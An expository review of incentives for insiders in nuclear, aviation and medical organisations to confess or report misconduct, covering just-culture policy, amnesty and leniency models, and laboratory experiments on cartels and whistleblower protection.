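# Incentives for insiders to disclose misconduct in high-hazard organisations

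## Why insiders stay silent, and what can be offered to them

Much of the work in aviation, nuclear power and medicine is done with nobody watching. A mechanic checks a valve or a nurse labels a tube of blood, and a signature is often the only evidence that the work was done. These workers and their colleagues therefore tend to know of errors, shortcuts and false records long before a regulator does. Employers and governments have tried many ways to get them to report what they know, including promises not to punish, lighter penalties for early confession, confidentiality, legal protection and money. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem.

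### What a technician has to weigh

Suppose a maintenance technician at a nuclear plant signed the record for a valve inspection he never did. He was behind schedule, and the valve had passed every earlier inspection. Some weeks later it bothers him. If he tells, the regulator may penalise him or bar him from the industry, his employer may dismiss him, and a prosecutor may charge him. His colleagues, some of whom may also have signed for work they didn't do, may turn on him. If he says nothing, he keeps his job and his friends unless somebody else finds out. If that happens, he faces the same penalties without any credit for coming forward, and the valve may have failed in the meantime.

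He would also have trouble predicting how severe the penalty would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its actions against individuals, and its *2024 Individual Actions* (2024) includes a radiation protection technician at the Hatch plant who received a notice of violation for copying old survey data instead of entering the areas he was supposed to measure. Two former employees of Mistras who had falsified calibration certificates for test equipment were criminally convicted and banned from NRC-licensed work for two and five years. The insider's employer could also be penalised. After three mechanics at the Turkey Point plant falsified inspection and maintenance records for a safety-related valve, the NRC proposed a $150,000 penalty against the company for this and a second violation, according to the agency's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2021.

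Insiders who stay silent may well be exposed by someone else. In April 2024 the head of Boeing's 787 programme told staff that a worker had noticed an irregularity in a required test of the joint between wing and body and had reported it to his manager. Several people had been recording the test as complete without performing it. Boeing informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), thanked the worker, and promised "swift and serious corrective action" for those who had falsified the records (Johnson, 2024, *Boeing faces new FAA probe after aircraft maker reports that workers falsified*).

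That worker made a third-party report, meaning an insider's disclosure of what someone else did, or of a hazard nobody in particular caused. The technician would be making a confession, a disclosure of his own error or misconduct. Someone who makes a third-party report mainly has to fear retaliation, which is harm done at work because of the disclosure. Public praise for one employee does not remove that fear. Rogelberg (2024) noted the same week that several other Boeing whistleblowers said the company had retaliated against them. Someone who confesses has to fear lawful punishment as well as retaliation.

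It also matters that the technician knew he had not done the work he signed for. Misconduct is a deliberate or reckless breach of a rule or duty, and signing was clearly misconduct. If he had misread a gauge, he would have made an honest error.

An insider also has to choose whether to tell a supervisor or safety office inside the company, or to go outside it to the regulator, a journalist or the public. Legal protection can depend on that choice. The NRC holds that US law protects nuclear workers even if they raise safety concerns only inside the company, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, but a third read the statute more narrowly. An internal disclosure may still reach the regulator. Quevedo (2012), in *Non-Punitive Is Not Easy*, described aviation authorities that used information from airlines' own reporting systems to find both the airline and its staff in violation. A journalist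 can keep an insider's name secret but cannot waive a penalty.

Fear may not be the main reason for silence. Antonio Cortés, a human-factors consultant interviewed in *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), thinks that when people decide whether to report, believing the report will lead to action often matters more than anything else. This is a practitioner's impression of voluntary hazard reporting, and someone deciding whether to admit to a forged record presumably thinks about their job first.

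### What each offer covers

The table sets out the main offers against the technician's risks.

| Offer | What it is | Risk it removes | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | A promise, usually with a deadline, not to punish past acts that people disclose | Punishment by whoever makes the promise | Other authorities, colleagues, anything done after the deadline |
| Immunity | A standing rule against punishing a person for an event he or she reports | The same, without a deadline | Other authorities, colleagues |
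| Waiver of sanction | A rule under which the authority may still find and record a violation but imposes no penalty if the report came in time | The fine or suspension | The finding itself, which an employer may act on |
| Leniency | A reduced penalty for those who confess, often largest for the first or earliest | Part of the penalty | The rest of it, dismissal, and the anger of colleagues whom the confession implicates |
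| Job-security guarantee | An employer's promise not to dismiss a person for what he or she discloses | Dismissal | Regulator, prosecutor, colleagues |
| Law against retaliation | A legal ban on harming a worker for a disclosure | Dismissal or demotion for having spoken, if he can prove it | Punishment for the act disclosed |
| Confidentiality | The recipient knows who the reporter is and keeps it secret (with anonymous reporting, nobody knows) | Colleagues' hostility, while the secret holds | Everything, once the facts identify him |
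| Reward | Money or another benefit for disclosing | None; it pays him for bearing the risk | All of them |

A promise generally binds only the party that makes it. The technician faces an employer, a regulator, a prosecutor and colleagues, and an amnesty from the employer doesn't bind the others. Regulators occasionally try to extend protection beyond their own decisions. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority told airlines that it expected them, too, not to punish staff who reported inadvertent lapses. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, said no US regulator had done this.

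Confidentiality protects an insider whose signature is on the record less than it protects most people. Even people who report hazards often get little protection from it. John Goglia, a former member of the US accident investigation board, told Pierobon that anyone who knows the operation can usually tell who reported an issue from the nature of the issue.

The law against retaliation may not protect the technician. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) excludes US nuclear workers who deliberately cause a violation "without direction from" their employer, and the current text of a related rule has the same exclusion. Good results do not restore the protection. In *Fields v. Florida Power*, summarised in the Labor Department's Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest, the NRC acknowledged that the employees' acts had a salutary effect but held that this did not excuse the risk they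 had knowingly taken. So the technician may keep his protection if a supervisor told him to sign, but he loses it if the idea was his own.

Leniency differs from the other incentives because insiders can lose by waiting to report. The reduction in penalty needed depends on the chance of detection, and economists have worked out this calculation in some detail. But generous terms can be abused. Quevedo found that some operators had used loosely drafted non-punitive programmes to escape penalties even where evidence showed that they had not acted in the interests of safety. Other programmes were also called non-punitive but punished the reporter whenever the report revealed a violation, so technicians have good reason to read the terms before reporting.

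### Just culture and its line

Most safety-critical industries now describe their approach as a just culture, a policy that excuses honest error and punishes recklessness and deliberate violation. James Reason, a British psychologist, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, did much to shape it. Reason's 1997 book on organisational accidents set out a decision tree for judging unsafe acts, and Marx's 2001 primer brought just culture to American hospitals.

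David Marx objected to disciplining people according to the outcome of their errors. One Texas hospital gave nurses 5 points for a medication error if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died, and more than 55 points could cost a nurse her job. An intoxicated nurse could therefore keep her job because her patient was unharmed, while a careful nurse could lose hers because her patient died. Marx proposed judging the person's choice, regardless of how it turned out. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he sorted conduct into three classes. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person believes is justified, such as when a nurse skips the second identity check on a patient she knows. Reckless behaviour is choosing to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx recommended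 that managers respond to error mainly by improving the system, to at-risk behaviour by coaching and to reckless behaviour by punishment.

Under this scheme, someone who breaks a rule on purpose is not necessarily reckless. In the primer, a phlebotomist switches off a bright light to placate an annoyed patient and labels the blood tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows that procedure requires labelling them at the bedside. She mislabels one, and the patient has a transfusion reaction. Marx does not call her reckless, because she saw no serious risk in what she did. He does call a technologist reckless for forging a colleague's initials on a blood check that never took place, which she does to avoid speaking to a supervisor she dislikes, even though the right blood goes out and nobody is hurt. The forger does not confess; her colleague spots the initials and reports her. The technician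 with the valve is much more like the forger than the phlebotomist.

Managers often add a substitution test. At Envision Healthcare, a US medical company, the test is whether any equivalently trained employee would have done the same thing. If so, punishing one person achieves little, and the cause probably lies in the training, the schedule or the design of the task. But the test can also excuse misconduct that has become a habit. A technician who signs for skipped checks passes if everybody else in the workshop does the same. Marx cites a US airline that traced more than half of its maintenance mishaps to a knowing violation of company policy, and he attributes most such violations to norms that had grown up over time. A regulator may still cite individuals for a failure they share. In August 2024 the NRC individually cited seven licensed operators at the Donald C. Cook plant for failing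 to complete a plant tour and review shift turnover procedures before resuming their duties.

Sidney Dekker, then at Lund University, objected to drawing any line between culpable and blameless acts. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) argues that no act is culpable in itself. A surgeon in New Zealand was charged with manslaughter after three patients died, but the deaths could equally count as a failure of training, of quality control or of the way hospitals admit foreign doctors. Reason's questions (did the person intend the action, did he knowingly break a procedure, was his training deficient?) only call for further judgements, because staff have to adapt written rules to get the work done, and somebody must decide afterwards which adaptations were violations. The important question is therefore who decides. A European directive of 2003 barred states from prosecuting people who report incidents,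 except for gross negligence, but let those states' courts determine what gross negligence was. A regulator that prosecutes may also have an interest in hiding its own poor oversight.

Dekker directly links prosecution to silence, citing a 50 per cent fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. The figure is second-hand and comes without the underlying counts. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling the cockpit voice recorders on their own flights after prosecutors won access to the recorder from a fatal 1995 crash.

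Marx's later account partly answers the objection. In the 2007 interview he says that local culture ends up deciding what is reckless, and that a hospital may declare it reckless to skip the "time out" (a pause before surgery to confirm patient and procedure), provided it then acts on the declaration. There is also a practical defence. An aviation safety network that Dekker himself quotes called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", since most people want some accountability after a mishap. AHRQ PSNet's interviewer put a similar point to Dekker, describing just culture as a pragmatic balance between fixing systems and drawing lines. Dekker accepts that someone must judge, but he wants organisations to decide in advance who that is, to include the practitioner's peers, and to keep the direct supervisor from handling the case first.

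The two positions differ less than they seem to, but Marx's reply offers little reassurance to anyone thinking of confessing. If the organisation decides what was reckless after it has heard the story, the technician has to confess without knowing how it will judge the conduct.

These policies would probably not protect him, because they normally exclude deliberate violations. The FAA's waiver for pilots covered only violations that were "inadvertent and not deliberate", and the British assurance covered "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches. Marx writes that nobody can expect people to report fraud in the interests of safety. One airline policy that Marx reprints excludes recklessness from its no-blame promise, but the company will still take a person's report into account when it decides on discipline.

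Evidence that people report more errors under such policies is therefore only partly relevant to whether they would confess to misconduct. Marx describes reporting as spreading in stages, from failed equipment to other people's mistakes, then to one's own errors and finally to one's own violations. If he is right, a good error-reporting system will eventually bring in reports of some deliberate breaches, at least where they accompanied an error. But the sequence is a consultant's illustration with no data behind it. He also warns that if every intentional deviation brings discipline, employees will falsely say they were following procedure when the error occurred.

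### What a count of reports can show

Suppose a plant's managers offer an amnesty, and reports of false sign-offs rise from 20 a year to 40. The managers can't tell from this rise alone whether the amnesty worked, because the number of reports is the number of false sign-offs multiplied by the share that people report, and they know neither figure.

| | False sign-offs | Share reported | Reports |
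|---|---|---|---|
| Before the amnesty | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| After, if candour doubled | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| After, if wrongdoing doubled | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| After, if wrongdoing rose and candour fell | 500 | 8% | 40 |

The safety office cannot tell the cases in the last three rows apart. A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret, since it may mean that there is less misconduct or that staff are more afraid to report it.

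Injuries may also go unreported, even though they are harder to hide than a skipped inspection. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among direct employees of US railways from 1997 to 2000, and 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. That is about 284 injuries per death for direct employees and 47 for contractors (the chapter prints 77 for contractors, which does not match its own counts). Contractors may have had fewer injuries per death, or been more reluctant to report them. The railway regulator had no reliable total for near misses.

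Some safety managers prefer to track the share of reports that are voluntary. At the airline Avion Express it is 70 to 75 per cent, and the head of safety there told Pierobon that voluntary reporting is the true measure of a safety culture. But the share also rises when events that staff must report become rarer, even if staff are no more candid.

Working out what share of events staff report requires an independent estimate of how many there were. The physician Lucian Leape needed one to tell a congressional subcommittee in the late 1990s that hospital systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors, a figure that Marx repeats. At the plant, auditors could redo a random 500 of the year's 10,000 inspections. If they found 10 false sign-offs, the best estimate for the whole year would be 200, and 20 reports would mean that staff disclosed one in ten. With so few cases, the true total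 could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 365, which puts the share reported between roughly 5 and 20 per cent. The estimate also assumes that the auditors can still tell, months later, whether anyone looked at the valve.

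## Economic models of confession and reduced penalties

Economists model an insider's decision to confess as a choice between the risk of a heavy penalty for staying silent and a certain but lighter penalty for confessing. The standard account of how light that penalty should be is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which showed that the right reduction leads offenders to confess without encouraging anyone to offend.

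### The penalty for confessing

Suppose an authority inspects people at random, catches each violator with probability p, and fines those it catches an amount f. A violator who says nothing expects to pay p × f, which is 20 if p is 0.2 and f is 100. Now suppose the authority charges anyone who confesses a smaller penalty, r, and takes no further action against them. A violator will confess if r is no more than p × f.

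He also had to decide whether to break the rule at all, by comparing what he would gain with the lower of the two costs. If r equals p × f, both costs are 20. His expected cost was also 20 before the authority offered a discount, so exactly the same people break the rule. A violator is then indifferent between confessing and staying silent, but a penalty of 19 makes confessing the better choice and hardly weakens deterrence.

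The authority gains because it does not need to inspect anyone who has confessed. If 300 of 1,000 workers break the rule and the authority inspects a fifth of those who have not confessed, confessions from all 300 reduce the number of inspections from 200 to 140. In the model these inspections find nothing, because everyone guilty has already confessed, but if the authority stopped inspecting for that reason, workers would soon stop confessing.

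To induce a confession, the discount has to be f × (1 − p), where f is the full penalty and p is the chance of being caught. A violator with a 20 per cent chance of being caught needs 80 per cent off, and one with a 90 per cent chance needs only 10 per cent off. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a far larger discount than someone who confesses when the case is nearly complete. They thought the discounts offered in practice were often too small.

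This analysis assumes that the violator acts alone, knows p and f, and cares only about his average loss. It also assumes that everyone faces the same p, inspections reveal the truth, the authority keeps its word, and nobody else punishes the violator. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the result little. People who dislike risk would pay somewhat more than 20 to avoid the gamble, so they are easier to persuade to confess. If inspectors miss a quarter of the violations they examine, the expected penalty for staying silent falls from 20 to 15, and r has to fall to 15 too. The cost of processing confessions can matter more, and Kaplow and Shavell gave it as one reason why drivers don't report their own illegal left turns.

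A violator might also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Suppose the authority charges 20 for confessing to the worst violation and 5 for confessing to a minor one. If it never inspected people who confessed to the minor violation, everyone guilty of the worst would confess to the minor one instead. To raise the expected penalty for lying to 20, it has to inspect about 16 per cent of those who confess to the minor violation and charge the full 100 to any who lied. Similarly, a technician who admits to signing for one unchecked valve may have signed for ten, so a regulator would be unwise to end the investigation immediately.

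### Adding the risk of dismissal

The formula leaves out the risk of being dismissed for confessing. Suppose losing his job would cost the technician L = 60, in the same units as the fine, and he puts the chance of dismissal after a confession at q = 0.5. His expected loss from confessing is then r + q × L, and he will confess only if this is less than p × f, his expected loss from silence. A full amnesty sets r to zero but still leaves him with an expected loss of 30, against 20 for silence, so he does not confess. With q unchanged, the authority would have to pay him more than 10 to come forward.

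A job-security guarantee can lower q, the chance of dismissal. If the technician believes the guarantee enough to put q at 0.1, his expected loss from dismissal falls to 6. The regulator could then impose any penalty up to 14 and still get the confession.

| Terms | Penalty for confessing | Expected loss from dismissal | Total cost of confessing | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 100 | 30 | 130 | 20 |
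| Full amnesty | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Job guarantee, penalty of 14 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Job guarantee, full amnesty | 0 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

Combining the guarantee with a full amnesty weakens deterrence. A technician who is thinking of skipping an inspection and confessing afterwards now expects to lose 6 instead of 20. If skipping the inspection saves him trouble worth 10, only the old terms deter him. A penalty of 14 restores the total to 20. It also replaces most of the threat of dismissal with a fine. This is an improvement in itself, because Kaplow and Shavell count dismissal among the costly sanctions that an employer can avoid by getting staff to confess.

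The example assumes that a technician caught by an inspector pays the fine but keeps his job. If he would certainly lose the job as well, silence would cost 0.2 × 160, or 32, and a bare amnesty at 30 would be just enough to bring him forward. The amnesty's effect therefore depends on how differently the employer treats people who confess and people it catches. More inspections would also help. If they raised p from 0.2 to 0.35, silence would cost 35, and the amnesty would work without a guarantee even if detection never led to dismissal.

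### When the damage can still be repaired

In the models described so far, confession is useful because it saves on inspections. In a hazardous industry, the greater benefit is that someone can then check the equipment at fault. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied violations whose damage the violator can still clean up. A firm that stays silent pays for the clean-up only if the authority catches it, whereas a firm that reports can start immediately.

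With p at 0.2, inspectors find 20 out of every 100 false sign-offs and leave 80 valves unchecked. If all 100 technicians confess, the plant can check every valve. Suppose that very generous terms raised the number of false sign-offs from 100 to 150, but everyone confessed within a week. The number of valves still unchecked after a week would fall from 80 to none. Whether this justifies the lost deterrence depends on how much harm an unchecked valve can do in a week, which ranges from almost none to an explosion, depending on the equipment.

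The timing of a confession also matters when the hazard can be repaired. A penalty reduction that stays the same for a year gives a technician no reason to hurry, so one that shrinks with each week of delay suits such hazards better.

### Accomplices and the race to confess

Misconduct often involves several people, any of whom could expose the others. According to a FREE Policy Brief (2016) on leniency, cartels, corruption and similar offences depend on trust among the wrongdoers, and leniency programmes are designed to undermine that trust.

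Suppose two technicians signed for the valve together, and the regulator offers a full amnesty to whoever confesses first and nothing to the second. Confessing still has an expected cost of 30 from dismissal. If the colleague keeps quiet, the technician faces the same choice as before, 20 for silence or 30 for confession. If the colleague confesses, silence costs 100. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being first, so each faces an expected cost of 80, with 50 from the fine and 30 from dismissal.

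| | Colleague stays silent | Colleague confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technician stays silent | 20 | 100 |
| Technician confesses | 30 | 80 |

A technician should confess once he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that his colleague will. An amnesty that failed with a lone technician can therefore work on a pair, even though each would prefer that both kept quiet. It works because each suspects that the other may confess, so two people who trust each other completely will ignore it.

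Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, built a theory of leniency on this distrust. In his model, a "courageous" programme gives the first party to report the fines that all the others pay, and large but finite fines then deter the offence altogether. Actual programmes are "moderate" in his terms because they only reduce or cancel the penalty. They may still deter the offence, partly because they protect defectors from the fine and, according to an earlier version of the paper, partly because they make joining the group riskier.

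Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, were more worried about side effects. In their model, firms fix prices period after period, and the authority sometimes opens a review. It then has to prove its case unless a firm hands over evidence, which is enough to convict them all. The firms can agree never to talk, or they can agree to collude until a review opens, confess, pay the reduced fines, and go back to colluding. Leniency interrupts more cartels and shortens investigations, but it also lowers the expected cost of price-fixing. Motta and Polo concluded that leniency is worth having when the authority has too few resources to prevent collusion in the first place.

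They also found that the discount must remain available after an inquiry has begun. Before then, the chance of a fine is too low to make confession attractive, so in their model a programme restricted to that period produces no confessions. Every firm that cooperates gets the discount in their main model, so firms do not need to race to confess. In an earlier version, they had found that limiting the discount to the first firm made the policy worse. The case for rewarding only the first is therefore weaker than the two-technician example suggests. Harrington (2008) distinguished three effects of amnesty. It lowers the expected penalty for betraying a cartel, but it also lowers the expected penalty for belonging to one, and it may lead members to race to confess first.

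Such a race may not be desirable among a plant's own staff. Distrust among price-fixers helps a competition authority, but maintenance crews have to rely on each other. A technician who thinks his workmates are waiting to report him may stop asking them for help after making an honest error.

### Amnesties that people expect

An amnesty that nobody foresaw cannot have encouraged the acts it forgives, because people committed them expecting the full penalty. This defence works only once, because people may then expect another amnesty. Suppose that after a first amnesty with job guarantees, the technicians think there is an even chance of another before an inspector catches them. The expected loss from skipping an inspection is now 13, halfway between 6 with an amnesty and 20 without one. Technicians who would gain between 13 and 20 from skipping it used to do the work, but will now skip it.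 Those who have already offended also have less reason to confess by the present deadline.

People can anticipate immunity when they decide whether to break a rule. If the technician's confession always earned him immunity and a job guarantee, he would never lose more than 6 by skipping an inspection. This is a strong reason to keep some penalty for deliberate violations, but it applies little to honest errors, because nobody plans them.

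Motta and Polo compared leniency with tax amnesties. An amnesty may reduce compliance if taxpayers fully anticipate it, but it could still be worth offering when the tax office lacks the means to catch evaders otherwise. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, was less hopeful. In his model, firms choose both whether and how much to collude, and if they are patient enough, leniency is ineffective and may even increase collusion.

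### Getting bad news in time

Much of the bad news that a plant's managers need early involves no misconduct, such as a repair that is going badly or a pump that probably won't last until the next shutdown. The person who knows about the problem expects to be blamed for it. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager who hires a worker for a project and cannot see how hard he works. Partway through, the worker privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. He tells her, truthfully or not, and she decides whether to cancel it.

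The employer's best contract pays most for success, least for a failure without warning, and an amount in between when she cancels the project on the worker's advice. Suppose success pays 100, an unannounced failure pays nothing, and she wants to hear about any project with less than a 30 per cent chance of success. She then has to pay 30 for a warning. A worker who sees a 10 per cent chance expects only 10 from keeping quiet, so he speaks up, while one who sees a 60 per cent chance expects 60 and carries on. As with confession, the offer works by setting a sure amount against a gamble.

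Paying for warnings weakens the incentive to work hard. A lazy worker whose project has a 5 per cent chance of success would have expected to earn 5. He now collects 30 for warning the manager, as much as a colleague whose harder work has raised his project's chance to just under 30 per cent. To keep people working hard, the manager has to pay more for success, which raises her wage bill. The problem arises because she cancels the project after a warning, so nobody learns how it would have turned out. If she only hedged against failure, for example by licensing another firm's technology, the project would still run to its end. She could then pay by result as before, and the warning would cost her nothing.

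Levitt and Snyder recommend that a manager cancel fewer projects than she will later want to. If success earns her 30 and failure loses her 30, she will want to cancel every project with less than an even chance of success. She does better to commit in advance to a lower cut-off, and to let some projects run even though she expects to lose money on them. If she cannot commit, asking for warnings may reduce effort so much that she would rather not ask.

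The operator of a nuclear plant can hardly leave a doubtful pump running to preserve incentives. It has to intervene, so it must either reward the warning or watch the work more closely, which Levitt and Snyder describe as the substitute. They add in a footnote that anyone worried about an airline mechanic's candour could send him along on the flight. In practice, someone who reports that his own repair is failing should fare worse than someone whose repair holds, but clearly better than someone who says nothing before his repair fails. If he would get the same reprimand for reporting the problem as for staying silent, he has no reason to report it.

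### Intimidation

Third-party reports raise a different problem, because the wrongdoer may be able to hurt the witness. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled an authority, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who could report him. In a plant, the agent might be a supervisor and the monitor one of his technicians. The supervisor threatens to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

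If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the technician talked. The supervisor can then threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes, and if the threat works he never has to carry it out. An authority that follows reports too closely therefore stops receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that it must weaken the link between reports and interventions, so that the supervisor cannot infer from an intervention whether anyone reported him.

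Suppose the supervisor dismisses the technician after any audit, which again costs the technician 60. If the authority audits after every report and at no other time, speaking up costs the technician the full 60. If it instead audits after 60 per cent of reports and also audits 30 per cent of unreported supervisors, reporting raises the chance of dismissal from 30 to 60 per cent, and the expected cost of speaking up falls to 18. Carrying out the threat also hurts the supervisor more, because it now sometimes means dismissing a technician who kept quiet.

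Ignoring 40 per cent of reports would be hard to defend if they concerned safety valves. The authority could instead act on every report and use random audits to hide whether the technician had reported, but it would need many audits. If it audited 30 per cent of unreported supervisors, the technician would still lose 42 by speaking up. It would have to audit 70 per cent to reduce that loss to 18.

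Harsher punishment of the offender may not help either. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, modelled offenders who may commit several offences in front of witnesses who fear retaliation. If conviction brings a severe penalty and the court combines the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, the witnesses' reports can become almost worthless as evidence and offences can remain frequent.

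Random audits protect a witness only if the supervisor could believe the audit was random. They do little for a witness who was the only other person present.

### Where real insiders differ

Kaplow and Shavell asked why some people stay silent when their model predicts that everyone confesses. The penalty discount may be too small. Some people underestimate the odds or the size of the penalty, or don't realise they have broken a rule. Others know from their circumstances that nobody is likely to catch them.

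If the technician thinks his chance of being caught is 1 in 20, he expects to lose only 5 by staying silent. He would lose 6 by confessing, even with a full amnesty and a job guarantee, so the most generous terms in the table would fail. The authority might do better to show him the true odds. Uncertainty can also help the authority sometimes. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) models an antitrust authority that can obtain confessions from firms because only the authority knows how strong its case is.

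Differences in the true odds of detection cause more trouble for the formula. Suppose the full penalty is 100, and half the violators face a 30 per cent chance of detection while the other half face 10 per cent. A penalty of 20 for confessing matches the average, but only the first half will accept it. Their expected penalty falls from 30 to 20, which weakens deterrence, while the people whose violations are hardest to find still don't confess. To reach them, the authority would have to set the penalty for confessing below 10, which would cut the first group's expected penalty by more than two-thirds. A single discount therefore weakens deterrence somewhat, and a rise in confessions may come mostly from people who were about to be caught.

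The models also leave out shame and loyalty. If facing his workmates after a confession would be as bad for the technician as a fine of 10, the largest penalty the regulator could charge under the job guarantee falls from 14 to 4. If confessing also exposed a friend, no penalty might be low enough. Conscience makes confession more likely. Someone who would pay 12 to stop worrying about the valve would confess under a bare amnesty, since 30 less 12 is below 20. Economists can test in the laboratory how people respond to penalties and rewards, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the ties between people who have worked together for ten years.

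The insider must also believe the offer. Once he has confessed, the authority has the evidence and may be tempted to charge the full fine. With the job guarantee and a full amnesty, confession costs him 6 plus 100 times the chance that the authority breaks its promise, so he confesses only if he is more than 86 per cent sure that it will keep it. If three separate authorities could each impose the full penalty, and he is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all three keep their promises is slightly below 86 per cent, so he stays silent.

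## Laboratory experiments on leniency, protection and rewards

Laboratory researchers can count unreported offences, which regulators and plant managers cannot do. They can also remove any doubt that the offer will be honoured, because the computer pays exactly the amounts stated in the instructions. Participants, usually students, can make money by breaking a rule, for example by fixing prices with another player or profiting at a third player's expense. Either the computer detects offences with a set probability or another participant decides whether to investigate. Anyone who knows of an offence may report it, on terms that differ between groups, and the researchers compare how often each group offends and reports.

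In price-fixing experiments, everyone who can report took part in the offence, so reporting means confessing. Experiments set inside a firm mostly study third-party reporting, where an employee reports a manager who broke the rule.

### Confession among price-fixers

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), in *Blowing the Whistle*, ran the first experiment on leniency and rewards in cartels. Three sellers of identical goods chose prices once, and in most groups they could discuss prices beforehand, at the risk of a fine of 10 per cent of revenue. Sellers who reported got no discount on the fine in one group, a reduced fine in another, and a share of the other sellers' fines in a third. According to *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), which built on this design, leniency deterred more cartels than the fine alone, but sellers who could earn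 a reward formed more cartels than those who faced only the fine.

These sellers met only once, so none had to deal again with a partner they had reported. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) thought this probably overstated the benefits of leniency, so they had the same people play together repeatedly. Leniency still reduced cartels and prices, but it did not make convicted groups less likely to collude again.

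Bigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in 2007 with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of sellers chose prices from 0 to 12 over at least 20 rounds, with an 85 per cent chance of keeping the same partner after each round. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180 points. If they agreed on 9 but one charged 7, that seller earned 296 points and the partner who kept to 9 earned 20.

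A pair that discussed prices counted as a cartel. Where cartels were illegal, the pair then had a 10 per cent chance in each round of being caught, and each seller would be fined 200 points. This risk lasted until the cartel was caught or reported. Sellers could report secretly, before they saw each other's prices, or publicly afterwards. In the fine-only group, a seller who reported still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing, and two who reported at the same time paid half each. In the reward group, a sole reporter paid nothing and also received the 200 points that the partner paid.

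| | No law | Fine only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs outside a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Pairs in a cartel, per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency cut price-fixing by more than half compared with fines alone, but it also led to more reported cartels. Multiplying the share of pairs in a cartel by the share of cartels reported gives about 5 reported cartels per 100 pairs in each round under fines alone and about 13 under leniency. An authority that saw only the reports might have wrongly concluded that price-fixing had more than doubled.

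The sellers who confessed were mostly betraying their partners. Under leniency, 70 per cent of those who undercut the agreed price also secretly reported the cartel in the same round, which let them take their partner's customers and avoid the fine, compared with only 0.2 per cent when reporting did not reduce the fine. This fits Spagnolo's theory that leniency works by making betrayal safer, but it is weak evidence about people who confess because something bothers them.

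Some sellers also confessed out of anger. In the fine-only group, 29 per cent of those whose partner had cheated reported publicly, although it cost them 200 points too. To test whether these sellers were trying to discipline their partners for later rounds, Bigoni and colleagues ran an extra group in which partners never met again. In that group, sellers whose partner had cheated reported more often, at 32 per cent against 20 per cent in the comparison group. The threat of such reports also helped hold cartels together. When the researchers removed the option to report, prices inside cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

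Leniency had a similar side effect. Fewer cartels formed, but their members undercut each other less often than sellers in the group with no law (37 per cent against 56 per cent), so the average price was about the same as with no law. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that sellers feared what would follow a betrayal. Under fines alone, close to 40 per cent of convicted pairs immediately formed a new cartel, but under leniency, pairs in which one seller had informed on the other almost never did.

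Rewards brought the lowest prices, although more sellers tried to form a cartel than under leniency (48 per cent against 38 per cent). Sellers could have taken turns reporting and collecting the reward, but no pair did. They proposed cartels in order to betray them, and 118 of the 120 cartels ended with a report in the first round. This is fairly harmless in a market, since a cartel that lasts one round hardly raises prices, but paying offenders to report joint offences could be dangerous in a plant. If a technician persuaded a colleague to sign for an unchecked valve and then reported them both for the money, the valve would still have gone unchecked for a while.

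### Protecting a witness's job

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested a job-security guarantee for witnesses. Their 648 participants, nearly all students in Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed each round. An employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which took 70 from a passive third party. An employee saw what the employer had done and could file a report asking a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report. An investigation always revealed the truth, and an employer found guilty paid a fine of 60. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40.

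Half the employees were strong workers, more productive than any replacement, and half were weak workers whom the employer could replace at a profit. Without protection, employers dismissed almost every weak worker, whether or not the worker had reported. They dismissed 30 per cent of the strong workers who reported and 1 per cent of those who did not, so some employers gave up profit to retaliate.

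The researchers then compared three forms of protection. In one group, any report protected the employee from dismissal. In the second, a report did so only if the prosecutor investigated it, and in the third, only if the investigation confirmed it.

| | No protection | Any report | Investigated report | Confirmed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong workers who reported a real offence | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
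| Weak workers who reported a real offence | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Strong workers who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Weak workers who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
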